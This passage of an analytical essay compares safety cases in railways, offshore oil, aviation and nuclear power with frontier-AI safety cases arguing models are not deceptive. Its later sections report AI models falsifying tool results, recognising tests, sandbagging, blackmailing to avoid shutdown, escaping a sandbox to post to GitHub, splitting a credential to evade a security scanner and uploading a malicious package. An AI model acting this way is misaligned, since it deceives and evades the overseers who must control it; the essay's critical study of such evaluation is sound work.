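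British railway safety cases drew similar complaints. After the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people, witnesses told Lord Cullen's inquiry that the safety cases were bureaucratic, and that companies relied on consultants to write them and produced them mainly to comply with the regulations. A former railway inspector, Major Holden, testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. These witnesses were describing inattention more than biased reasoning. Inattention is also a serious fault, but it's a different one, and it calls for reviewers with the time and the duty to read the safety cases.

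### What the offshore accident figures can show

Leveson gave no source for the high accident rates she attributed to offshore oil, and a comparison between industries could not show that safety cases explain them. Drilling into high-pressure reservoirs is dangerous in ways that flying passengers is not, so a difference in accident rates would reflect the work as well as the regulations. Comparing countries within one industry is better. The US presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon, which Leveson advised, reported in 2011 that from 2004 to 2009 the offshore industry's fatality rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both.

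That goes against Leveson's claim, but it is weak evidence for safety cases. "European waters" include Norway's, and Norway sets goals for operators without requiring each one to get a British-style safety case accepted. The European regulators also had many more inspectors per installation, which could explain the difference even if safety cases had no effect.

The figure also counts the wrong accidents for this purpose. Most offshore deaths happen one or two at a time, in falls, lifting operations and helicopter crashes, whereas safety cases are mainly intended to prevent explosions and fires that kill dozens. The rates of these two kinds of accident do not always rise and fall together. Deepwater Horizon exploded, killing 11 workers, on a day when managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

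Major accidents would be the right thing to count, but there are too few of them. Suppose one country's regime allows an average of one major accident per decade and another's allows two, so the first is twice as safe. If accidents occur independently and follow a Poisson distribution, the safer country has about a 39 per cent chance of having at least as many accidents as the other in a given decade. Over 30 years, the chance is still about 20 per cent. A researcher with a complete and honest record of both countries could easily reach the wrong conclusion, and countries also change their equipment, workforces and rules over 30 years.

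A before-and-after comparison, such as Rushby's figure for the fall in UK offshore accidents, has a different problem, which is that some of the improvement must be due to the shock of the Piper Alpha disaster rather than the regulations. Oil & Gas UK, the industry's trade body, puts the industry's spending on safety after Piper Alpha at about £1 billion, on measures such as moving emergency shutdown valves and improving escape routes. Companies began this work before the safety case regulations came into force in 1993.

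Wilkinson is right that Leveson's claim about higher accident rates lacks support, but he and other defenders of safety cases cannot show that safety cases lowered the rate either. The accident numbers are consistent with safety cases having helped, with their having had no effect while better inspectors and new valves reduced accidents, and possibly with their having done mild harm that the new valves concealed.

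### The same failures without a safety case

Critics of safety cases need to show that the format makes bias worse, so it matters whether the same bias appears where nobody writes safety cases. NASA did not work under a British-style safety case regime, but Haddon-Cave found 12 parallels between the organisational causes of the Nimrod accident and those of the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. One was "success-engendered optimism". Insulating foam had struck Shuttles on earlier launches without destroying one, and NASA's managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

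The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test, because civil aviation is the industry Leveson cites as a success without safety cases. Two of these airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

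American regulators do not ask for a safety case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes detailed requirements, and the manufacturer shows that its aircraft complies with them. The FAA delegates much of the checking to authorised representatives, who are employees of the manufacturer acting on the FAA's behalf.

Boeing's engineers rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which ranks above minor but below hazardous and catastrophic. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing checked this in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the engineers had simulated only the unwanted nose-down movement, not the sensor failure that would cause it. The test pilots therefore did not have to cope with the shaking control column and other alerts that the same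 failure would set off.

Boeing's engineers tested their assumption in conditions where it was likely to hold, much as the students in Wason's experiment kept proposing sets of numbers they expected to fit. The real crews had to deal with the movement and the distracting alerts at the same time.

Boeing also had a contrary result from a simulator test in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the outcome catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee in 2020. The committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, and Boeing did not fix this before putting the system into service. Boeing had also increased how far the system could move the aircraft's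 stabiliser in a single activation, to about four times the distance in the original design.

As with the Nimrod, confirmation bias is only part of the explanation. Boeing had a strong commercial interest in keeping pilot training short. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. In 2021 it admitted, in an agreement with the US Department of Justice, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. A representative under such pressure may recognise a flaw but not report it.

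The MAX shows that this kind of failure can happen without a safety case, but a safety case could still make the bias worse. Measuring that effect would require comparing the two systems at the same companies on similar products, roughly as Ladkin did informally among his assessor colleagues.

Leveson's supporters might object that Boeing's safety assessment was effectively a safety case, since Boeing wrote it, chose the tests and drew the conclusion. The objection has some merit, but it broadens the critique from safety cases to any arrangement that lets developers judge the safety of their own products. A regulator could not solve that problem by banning one type of document. The FAA could have avoided it only by doing far more of the analysis itself, with specialists it would have had to hire.

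A safety case might even have helped, because it has to state the assumptions its argument depends on. "Pilots will recognise the failure and respond within a few seconds" would have been a visible claim that needed evidence, and a sceptical reviewer could have asked what else would be happening in the cockpit. But stating an assumption helps only if somebody reads it, and QinetiQ signed without opening the Nimrod reports it had available.

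### Where safety cases get credit

Haddon-Cave still supported safety cases after Nimrod. His review recommended that the Ministry keep them but write them in-house, with much more help from front-line staff, and in 2017 he called them "invaluable" if used properly. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but declined to rename safety cases "risk cases".

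Several senior railway executives also told Lord Cullen's Ladbroke Grove inquiry that they were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions to safety cases had been. An assistant chief inspector of railways, by contrast, called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases completely ineffective. In these accounts, and in the Vectra review of Britain's offshore regime, the benefit comes from the thinking people do while they prepare the document, so a company that buys the document from a consultant gets little of that benefit.

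In Britain's nuclear industry, a safety case made a known hazard harder to ignore. The reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland had cores built from graphite bricks, which crack as they age. If enough bricks crack, the core might distort and obstruct the control rods that shut the reactor down. The safety case for one of the two reactors set a limit of 350 cracks of the most worrying kind. After an inspection in 2018, the operator, EDF, estimated that there were about 370, and the reactor stayed shut.

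The inspection, not the safety case, found the cracks, but the safety case included a limit set before anyone knew the result. For the Nimrod, nobody had said in advance how many fuel leaks or ruptured ducts would be too many, so each new one could be reconciled with the belief that the aircraft was safe.

EDF then wrote a new safety case with a higher limit, and in August 2020 the Office for Nuclear Regulation let the reactor restart for about six months of operation. A critic could say that EDF raised the limit because the reactor had failed to meet the old one. EDF could answer that the first limit was deliberately cautious and that two more years of analysis justified a higher one. The two safety cases alone would not have been enough to decide between these accounts, but the regulator had its own graphite specialists and the power to keep the reactor shut, so it could decide on technical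 grounds.

### What the research can support

This is thin evidence for deciding whether safety cases work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who favour safety cases, also call the evidence poor. The broadest attempt to assemble it is a 2017 report for NASA by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill. They surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, then grouped the claims made for safety cases into seven benefits. For each benefit, they described how it was supposed to come about and listed the evidence for and against it.

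Interviews with people who write safety cases are useful for learning what practitioners believe, but they can't show how the same people would have done with another method. Practitioners who think the method is a waste of time may also have left the field or declined the interview.

In 2015 Patrick Graydon, a researcher at NASA, surveyed proposals for writing safety arguments in formal logic. He thought it unclear whether this would improve the arguments enough to be worth its cost, and suggested experiments to find out. He and his colleague Michael Holloway later examined techniques for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. The inventors usually had not tested their techniques in controlled experiments or against historical cases. They typically gave one worked example in which the calculation produced a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway then found cases in which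 it produced implausible ones.

The inventors made the mistake that Leveson attributes to safety case authors, offering a favourable example without looking for unfavourable ones. Graydon and Holloway, who had no stake in the techniques, did look for them. They were studying add-ons to safety cases, so their result doesn't show whether an ordinary safety case helps or harms. It does suggest that researchers in this field have accepted weak evidence for their methods.

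In 2006 William Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and a fourth colleague surveyed real safety arguments for logical fallacies and sorted them into a taxonomy that includes circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. The survey shows that these faults occur in practice and that reviewers can find them by reading. But it covered only a few arguments and had no comparison group of engineers who justified their systems another way.

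Accident inquiries supply the most detailed evidence, but that evidence is biased because they examine only safety cases that have already failed. Suppose that a ministry holds 200 safety cases, of which 60 are as careless as the Nimrod's and 140 are sound. Over a decade, one in 20 of the careless ones and one in 100 of the sound ones is followed by a major accident. The ministry should expect three accidents from the first group and 1.4 from the second. Someone who read only the inquiry reports would find that about two thirds of the safety cases in them were careless, when the true proportion across the ministry is 30 per cent.

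Judgments can also err in the other direction, because the benefits of safety cases are much harder to see than their failures. If an engineer moves a fuel pipe because of something she noticed while writing a safety case, and this prevents a fire, nobody holds an inquiry. The benefits of aviation's detailed rules are hard to see for the same reason, which is one reason not to judge those rules by the 737 MAX alone.

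Inquiries are still good evidence of how safety cases go wrong. Haddon-Cave could question the people responsible and read their files, and he established in detail how an entire chain of authors, customers and advisers let H73 through. That justifies guarding against the same failures elsewhere, but it doesn't show how common they are. Aerossurance quotes him as finding a dozen faults in "a significant proportion" of the Ministry's safety cases, including arguing for safety without asking what might make the system unsafe. This finding goes beyond a single accident, but he did not say what the proportion was.

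To find out, a regulator would need to draw safety cases at random from its files, including those for systems that have never had an accident, and pay engineers who had no part in the cases to search for hazards missing from them. If it did the same with systems approved under detailed rules, it would have the comparison that both Leveson and Wilkinson lack.

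## Are claims that a model is not deceptive more exposed to this bias?

Claims that a model is not deceptive are probably more exposed to this bias, because the evidence for them needs more interpretation. Nobody disputed that a hot air duct had ruptured on Nimrod XV227, but when a coding agent reports a result it never obtained, someone has to decide whether it lied, made a mistake or did something in between. That person usually works for the company that wants to release the model.

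Anthropic faced this decision with Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in early 2026. Its testers found that the model sometimes showed "locally deceptive behavior" on difficult tasks, such as falsifying the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model concluded that the simple goal of completing assigned tasks explained the pattern of lapses well, and that the pattern did not suggest a dangerous hidden goal. That reading is reasonable, but if the model had the true result and reported another, it knowingly misled its user, whatever the reason. This leaves only the narrower claim that the model has no dangerous hidden goal. Authors and readers can shift to that claim from the broader one, that the model is not deceptive, without noticing.

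### Looking and finding nothing

Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests such as birdstrike trials are only one step in showing this. They complain that AI developers mostly argue that a model is safe because it did nothing bad in tests.

Developers cannot yet do much better than look for deception and report that they found none. An engineer can trace a brake controller's circuits and show that no single fault locks the wheels, but Anthropic writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to determine whether they are deceptive by studying the model alone. It notes that neuroscience cannot rule out deception in people either. Its case for Opus 4.6 therefore combines three claims: that models trained by its usual methods are unlikely to have dangerous hidden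 goals, that its assessment found no evidence of any, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. The second claim adds little without the third, because finding no hidden goals is evidence only if the assessment would have found them had they existed.

Anthropic has tested how well its audits find misbehaviour by deliberately making models misbehave and then auditing them. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified the planted behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. One of the three it missed was a model quietly holding back effort on research, which looks much like ordinary weakness. In another, a person working with an automated auditor caught all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two benign ones, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they did. Only one exercise involved a serious effort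 to make the fault hard to find, and it used Claude Haiku 3.5, a much weaker model than Opus 4.6.

Suppose an audit catches seven in ten deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If the audit finds nothing, a reviewer who began by thinking honesty and deception equally likely should put the probability of deception at 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3), or about 23 per cent. The reviewer's starting estimate matters at least as much as the audit. A reviewer who began at 20 per cent would end at about 7 per cent, and one who began at 1 per cent would end at 0.3 per cent.

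An aircraft engineer can often use decades of failure records to make an initial estimate of how likely a pump is to fail. No such records exist for deceptive models, so a safety case's author has to choose an initial probability that the model is deceptive. Because the other evidence is weak, this choice largely determines the conclusion, and an author who already trusts the model will probably choose a low probability.

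Anthropic bases its starting expectation mainly on its earlier models, which people used widely without seeing warning signs of a hidden goal. This resembles the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", though Anthropic is much more careful. The company writes that it cannot use the argument for all future models, because it depends on the new model being similar to the old one. It also considers a model that does nothing noticeable for months after release because it has decided it cannot risk being caught. Anthropic thinks such a model is very unlikely to arise without earlier failures that would have given a warning. But a clean record cannot help rule out such a model, because an honest model would have the same record.

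The developer also designs the tests and decides what a worrying score is. In one test, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden side task while appearing to work only on its main task. The model succeeded 18 per cent of the time when monitors could read its reasoning, more often than other recent models. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no human baseline or other basis for a clear threshold of concern. It still takes some reassurance from the result because the test could have revealed concerning abilities and did not. Without a threshold, it is hard to know what score would have revealed them. By contrast, the Hunterston safety case set a limit of 350 cracks before anyone knew how many there were.

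Anthropic infers from the 18 per cent that a model of similar ability with a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". But the chance of catching it depends on how often it tries. If its attempts are independent, the probability that five in a row would all succeed is 0.18⁵, or about 1 in 5,000. A model that tried only once would succeed nearly one time in five. Anthropic had a second test for models that misbehave very rarely, but it reports no confidence in the result because the testers had not drawn out the model's full ability. This part of the argument is therefore weakest against a deceptive model that rarely tries, which is the kind Anthropic most needs to rule out.

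### When the model recognises the test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, and investigators could read it. An AI model might learn in training to detect tests and behave differently during them without anyone intending it, and its developer has no comparable code to read.

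AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its evaluation scenarios from deployment data when prompted to do so, though a model with this ability might never use it unprompted. Anthropic used tools that interpret a model's internal activity to check whether Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, suspected tests unprompted. The tools indicated that the model suspected a test without writing this down in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural testing, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

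A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a moderate effect, mainly on the model's willingness to go along with harmful requests. To check further, it ran most of its crucial evaluations both with and without suppressing internal signals that might lead the model to believe it was in a test. This is a good experiment, but it works only to the extent that Anthropic has found the right signals. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was not hiding important problems, but METR (2026), an independent evaluator that reviewed the risk report, saw a risk that this awareness had weakened the results.

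A model's belief that it is in a test can also make its behaviour worse. In 2026 Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic judged that the environment contained clear evidence that it was connected to the real internet, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer, the model still took offensive actions. A developer could have cited the model's reasoning to excuse the episode as confusion in an unrealistic test.

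In the earlier example of selective reporting, an honest model passed each test with probability 0.95 and a deceptive one with probability 0.70. Evaluation awareness can nearly close this gap. If the deceptive model recognises 96 per cent of the tests and behaves like an honest model in those, its overall pass rate is 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.70, or 0.94.

Suppose the model under review passes twenty independent tests, and the team reports every test it ran. An honest model would pass all twenty with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and the deceptive one with probability 0.94²⁰, or about 0.29. A reviewer who was initially 50 per cent confident that the model was honest should become only 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.29), or about 55 per cent, confident. The result depends heavily on how many tests the deceptive model recognises.

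| Share of tests the deceptive model recognises | Its pass rate | Reviewer's belief in honesty after twenty passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 99.8% |
| Half | 0.825 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.925 | 63% |
| 96% | 0.94 | 55% |
| All | 0.95 | 50% |

By this arithmetic, twenty passes would still be strong evidence if a deceptive model recognised only 29 per cent of tests, at random. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because a routine coding task is easy to make realistic, while a scenario that offers the model a chance to disable its own monitoring tends to look contrived. The deceptive model may therefore recognise the few tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, and the reviewer would learn almost nothing from its passes on the rest.

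Adding tests does not help much either. If an honest model passes 95 per cent of tests and a deceptive one passes 94 per cent, an honest model would need to take about 3,100 independent tests, on average, to raise a reviewer's confidence in its honesty from 50 to 95 per cent. Thousands of variations on one scenario are not thousands of independent tests.

Nobody knows how often a deceptive model would pass, because nobody has deceptive frontier models to test. An author who reports twenty passes without addressing that rate omits half of what the reviewer needs to weigh the result. Most readers will then assume, as the author would like them to, that a deceptive model would have failed.

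Weak evidence that a model is not deceptive also limits other safety arguments. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated confidence in part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95 per cent confidence overall required about 99.3 per cent in each. This type of argument also depends on the model not having failed its capability tests on purpose. If the developer can justify only 77 per cent confidence in that claim, confidence in the whole argument cannot exceed 77 per cent, however hard the other tests were.

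### What developers have conceded

Anthropic's documents contain a good deal of evidence against their own conclusions, usually within the argument itself. In the section claiming that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals, Anthropic calls evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for its assessments. A few pages later it writes that it has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It also concedes that it cannot fully rule out rare misbehaviour in situations it did not test. These admissions help readers weigh the conclusions, and an author trying only to win the argument would have left several of them out.

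Anthropic's overall risk ratings have also risen, which is the unwelcome direction for a developer. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible" in a pilot report of October 2025, and used nearly the same words for Opus 4.6. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the April 2026 rating for Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

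A company that could only confirm its own safety would not have made the August change. But Axios reports that a series of incidents prompted it, and a method that is corrected mainly after incidents will be corrected too late for the first serious one. The scale also relies only on words such as "very low" and "low", which do not commit the author to a figure. Buhl and colleagues' example defined unacceptable risk as a probability, so a reader could work out what would contradict it.

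A claim's details can also go beyond the evidence. Anthropic published the April assessment in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), then revised the text three days later to make clear that its testers had attacked one key component of the training monitor, not the full system. The correction was small and prompt, but a reader of the first version could have thought the test covered the full system.

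Section 5.2 of the August report covers the company's own shortcomings. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several of them, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading. The grading matters for claims that a model is not deceptive, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well. In February, Anthropic had justified its limited trust in Opus 4.6's reasoning by stating that it did not train models in ways that directly encouraged reasoning to look a particular way. It would need to check that premise again for any model affected by the exposure.

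In the opening summary of *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed failures it saw during limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post a task's results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the task's public instructions asked for a submission to GitHub, where programmers share code. The model followed the public instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that kept it off the internet, then made the submission.

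In another task, a security scanner blocked the model because it detected a login credential. To get round the scanner, the model split the credential into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them when the program ran. It explained this purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A developer could truthfully claim that the model had not deceived its user, although it had deceived a safeguard that the developer relied on. A claim that a model is not deceptive therefore has to specify whether misleading an automated overseer counts as deception.

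OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Here again, the developer assessed the severity of its own safeguards' misses and cited a short period without serious problems.

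OpenAI also concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", its existing policy of releasing models in stages and learning from each stage. This has some merit, since limited use did expose the failures before wider release. But the company could equally have concluded that its evaluations were too weak to justify even the limited use. The model had already put its work on a public site, where other people copied the method before OpenAI could contain it.

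Even so, the pause was probably unwelcome. OpenAI credits the same model with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, yet it withdrew access after seeing the model's behaviour. A developer can evidently act on bad news about its own product. The episode tells us less about deception, because these failures were visible and the model openly explained at least one of them. If the model had hidden its misbehaviour, OpenAI would not have had this reason to pause.

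### Is the safety case the problem?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the format itself would make this worse. In Redwood's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects", meaning that it would make researchers worse at finding the truth, because their task would be to argue that a model is safe. Leveson makes the same objection, but Greenblatt also expects that an AI company very likely would not stop if its researchers failed to make a good case. A nuclear operator whose safety case fails, by contrast, may not get a licence. When researchers expect the release to go ahead anyway, their safety case mostly affects how good the company looks.

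Greenblatt would have companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. These would contain the strongest evidence for and against danger, records of incidents and employees' views, but need not state a level of risk. He acknowledges the objection that developers should have to prove safety, and that when evidence is scarce, "they cannot show that it is safe" sounds like a reason to stop, while "nobody has shown that it is dangerous" sounds like permission. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their faults would not lead to strong action. He would allow a safety case inside the risk report, where others could criticise it.

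Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a badly done safety case. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", in which the document only rubber-stamps a decision. They argue that a properly done safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, which is what Greenblatt wants developers to do. They think his criticism applies more to the way AI developers have adapted the method than to the method itself.

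This reply defends the ideal, but Greenblatt's argument is a prediction about what particular companies would do under commercial pressure. The Ministry of Defence already had the ideal when it signed off the Nimrod's safety case. Evidence from development also has the same weakness as evidence from final tests if a model can recognise the tests. Feakins and colleagues mention a training method that, according to OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They treat the remainder as a risk for the developer to accept. But the measured rate could also fall because the model became better at recognising the tests, and the developer would have to rule that out before accepting the smaller figure.

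Anthropic's experience suggests that Greenblatt's remedy differs less from a safety case than it sounds, because the company's risk reports still argue for safety. Sam Bowman, who leads alignment research there, explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) that the company chose the name "risk report" because AI safety lacks the rigour that other industries associate with safety cases. He describes the first report as a 60-page document on why the company thinks the risk is very low. The report on Opus 4.6 likewise opens with a statement that it argues the model does not pose a significant risk.

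Bowman's account also contains evidence that a team can find flaws in its case while arguing for a conclusion, as defenders of safety cases promise. His team planned to argue separately that the model could not cause a catastrophe, that it did not want to, and that the company would stop it if it tried. They dropped this plan after finding that none of the three arguments was strong enough. They also found an untracked problem with file permissions that several of their arguments depended on.

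But the report could not affect the release of Opus 4, which had come out about five months earlier, in May 2025. Anthropic (2025) called the work an early pilot that was "not currently load-bearing" under the company's policy. Since nothing depended on the answer, the authors had less to lose by being candid. The format will face a harder test when an honest answer would delay a product.

### Seeing deception that is not there

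Researchers who look for deception can have the opposite bias. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which her trainers took as evidence of language. The field collapsed after Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for the same result with his own chimpanzee, recorded and counted every exchange and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

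Summerfield and his colleagues at AISI see similar conditions in AI safety, where many researchers belong to a close community that already expects dangerous AI soon, and a striking example of a lying model attracts attention. In the best-known example, from the GPT-4 system card, the model claimed to be blind to get a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA. Later retellings usually left out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser for the model.

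Summerfield and colleagues' more serious complaint is that some studies lack control conditions. In one study, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after researchers instructed them to. The researchers warned governments about models hiding their abilities, but the result is also what one would expect from models that follow instructions. In other studies, researchers gave a model a goal to achieve at all costs and then told it to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating the conflict with a harmless story, such as contradictory advice about which dessert to recommend. If the model wavered just as much, the original result would be about conflicting instructions, and only the story would have made it seem threatening.

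They apply the same scepticism to claims of evaluation awareness. They argue that a model's ability to label a transcript as a test when asked shows that it can sort transcripts, but not that it knows when it is being tested itself. This objection applies to their own institute's finding that models can distinguish tests from deployment data when prompted. It applies less to Anthropic's experiments, which tested for unprompted suspicion and changes in behaviour.

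Some of the 2026 evidence avoids these criticisms. Nobody wrote a story to tempt OpenAI's model into splitting a credential, and the package that Mythos 5 uploaded reached a real public repository. The criticisms still apply to the work of Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who had reported models blackmailing a user to avoid shutdown. In 2026 they described four more failures, including agents that covertly changed code, but these again came from simulations. Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who works with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reports never seeing them lie in a clear and obviously intentional way, but often seeing extremely misleading output on very hard tasks.

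A developer's bias toward seeing error and a researcher's bias toward seeing deception do not cancel out. Given one misleading report from a coding agent, the developer can call it a mistake and a researcher who studies scheming can call it a lie, and each will find that it confirms what they already thought. They would learn more by comparing how often the agent wrongly reports success with how often it wrongly reports failure. If the agent is merely careless, it should sometimes report failure when it has succeeded. If nearly all its errors make its work look better, carelessness is a poor explanation. Training that rewarded good-looking reports might still explain the pattern without any intention to deceive, but the developer could no longer call the errors random.

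## Do required counter-arguments find what authors miss?

A standard could require a developer to present the unfavorable interpretation of its evidence alongside the favorable one, and to explain why the unfavorable one is wrong. Safety engineers already have methods for this. Limited evidence suggests that these methods reveal problems that someone in the company half knew about but never had a reason to mention. They help less when nobody knows the answer, as is often the case when a developer asks whether its model is deceptive.

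### Three kinds of doubt

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a safety case, and engineers sort them by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is bad. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim.

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built a method on these doubts called eliminative argumentation. One of their examples is a light that should come on when someone presses a switch. An engineer writing an ordinary safety case would look for evidence that it does, perhaps by pressing the switch a few times. With eliminative argumentation, she first lists ways the light could fail, such as a dead bulb, no power or a disconnected switch. Each would rebut the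 claim that the light will come on, so she has to eliminate them one by one.

She shakes the bulb to check it. A broken filament rattles, and she hears nothing, so the bulb seems fine. But she might be hard of hearing, which would undermine her evidence. The bulb might also be an LED, which has no filament and would be silent even if dead. That would undercut the step from "no rattle" to "working bulb". Once a colleague also hears no rattle and the label shows that the bulb has a filament, she can rule out a dead bulb and check the power. The list of possible causes needs checking too, because the argument assumes that the light cannot fail in some fourth way.

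Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express confidence as a count, such as two doubts eliminated out of three. They do not convert this to 67 per cent, because the remaining doubt could turn out to be justified.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, make the search for doubts part of a stricter framework for writing safety cases. They use only two of the labels and count bad evidence as a form of undercutting. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers often deal with defeaters only implicitly, since they all question their own arguments as they write. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to do this explicitly, using counterclaims, recorded defeaters and counter-cases.

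A counterclaim is the negation of a claim. For each piece of evidence, the author asks how likely it would be if the claim were true, and how likely if the counterclaim were true. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to compare the two, including this measure:

(P(evidence | claim) − P(evidence | counterclaim)) ÷ (P(evidence | claim) + P(evidence | counterclaim))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence in favour of the claim, near 0 for evidence that fits both equally well, and negative for evidence against the claim. For the twenty passed honesty tests in the earlier example, the result is above 0.99 if a deceptive model never recognises a test, but about 0.11 if the model recognises 96 per cent of them.

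Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these judgements and think that "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to get the benefit. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) came to much the same view in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which reviews Google DeepMind's 2025 case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. They graded the evidence in words because they found probabilities too subjective. They judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not show top human-level stealth on those tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. The two people who did the weighing thought it was worthwhile because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the grades directly useful.

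Recorded defeaters are a written list of the doubts the author has raised and what she did about each. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, an analyst supports a reliability claim with the evidence that a system "passed N tests". Asked whether an unreliable system could also do this, she realises that it could, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored. She changes the wording to N successive successes with no other failures. The team in the earlier example, which reported five passes out of ten tests, could not truthfully have used the new wording.

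A counter-case is a full argument for the opposite conclusion, that the system is not safe. It is easier to complete than a safety case because one strong objection is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a different team write the counter-case and start from the doubts the safety case claims to have answered. They acknowledge that a team working entirely on its own might raise irrelevant doubts, and in 2020 they said the usefulness of counter-cases had yet to be evaluated.

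### Doubts that will not go away

No author can remove every doubt from a safety case. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system that can tolerate two faults, which its designers have good reason to think is enough for any expected mission. Three faults could still occur, so the designers should estimate how likely that is and how bad it would be, decide whether to accept the risk, and record the decision in the safety case. The evaluators finish with what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement, which sets out their understanding of the system, their opinion of the case, and whether the system should go into use.

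These leftover doubts add up, as they did in the seven-part argument about cyberattacks. An author who judges each one separately can therefore accept them all as small without ever considering whether the total is acceptable.

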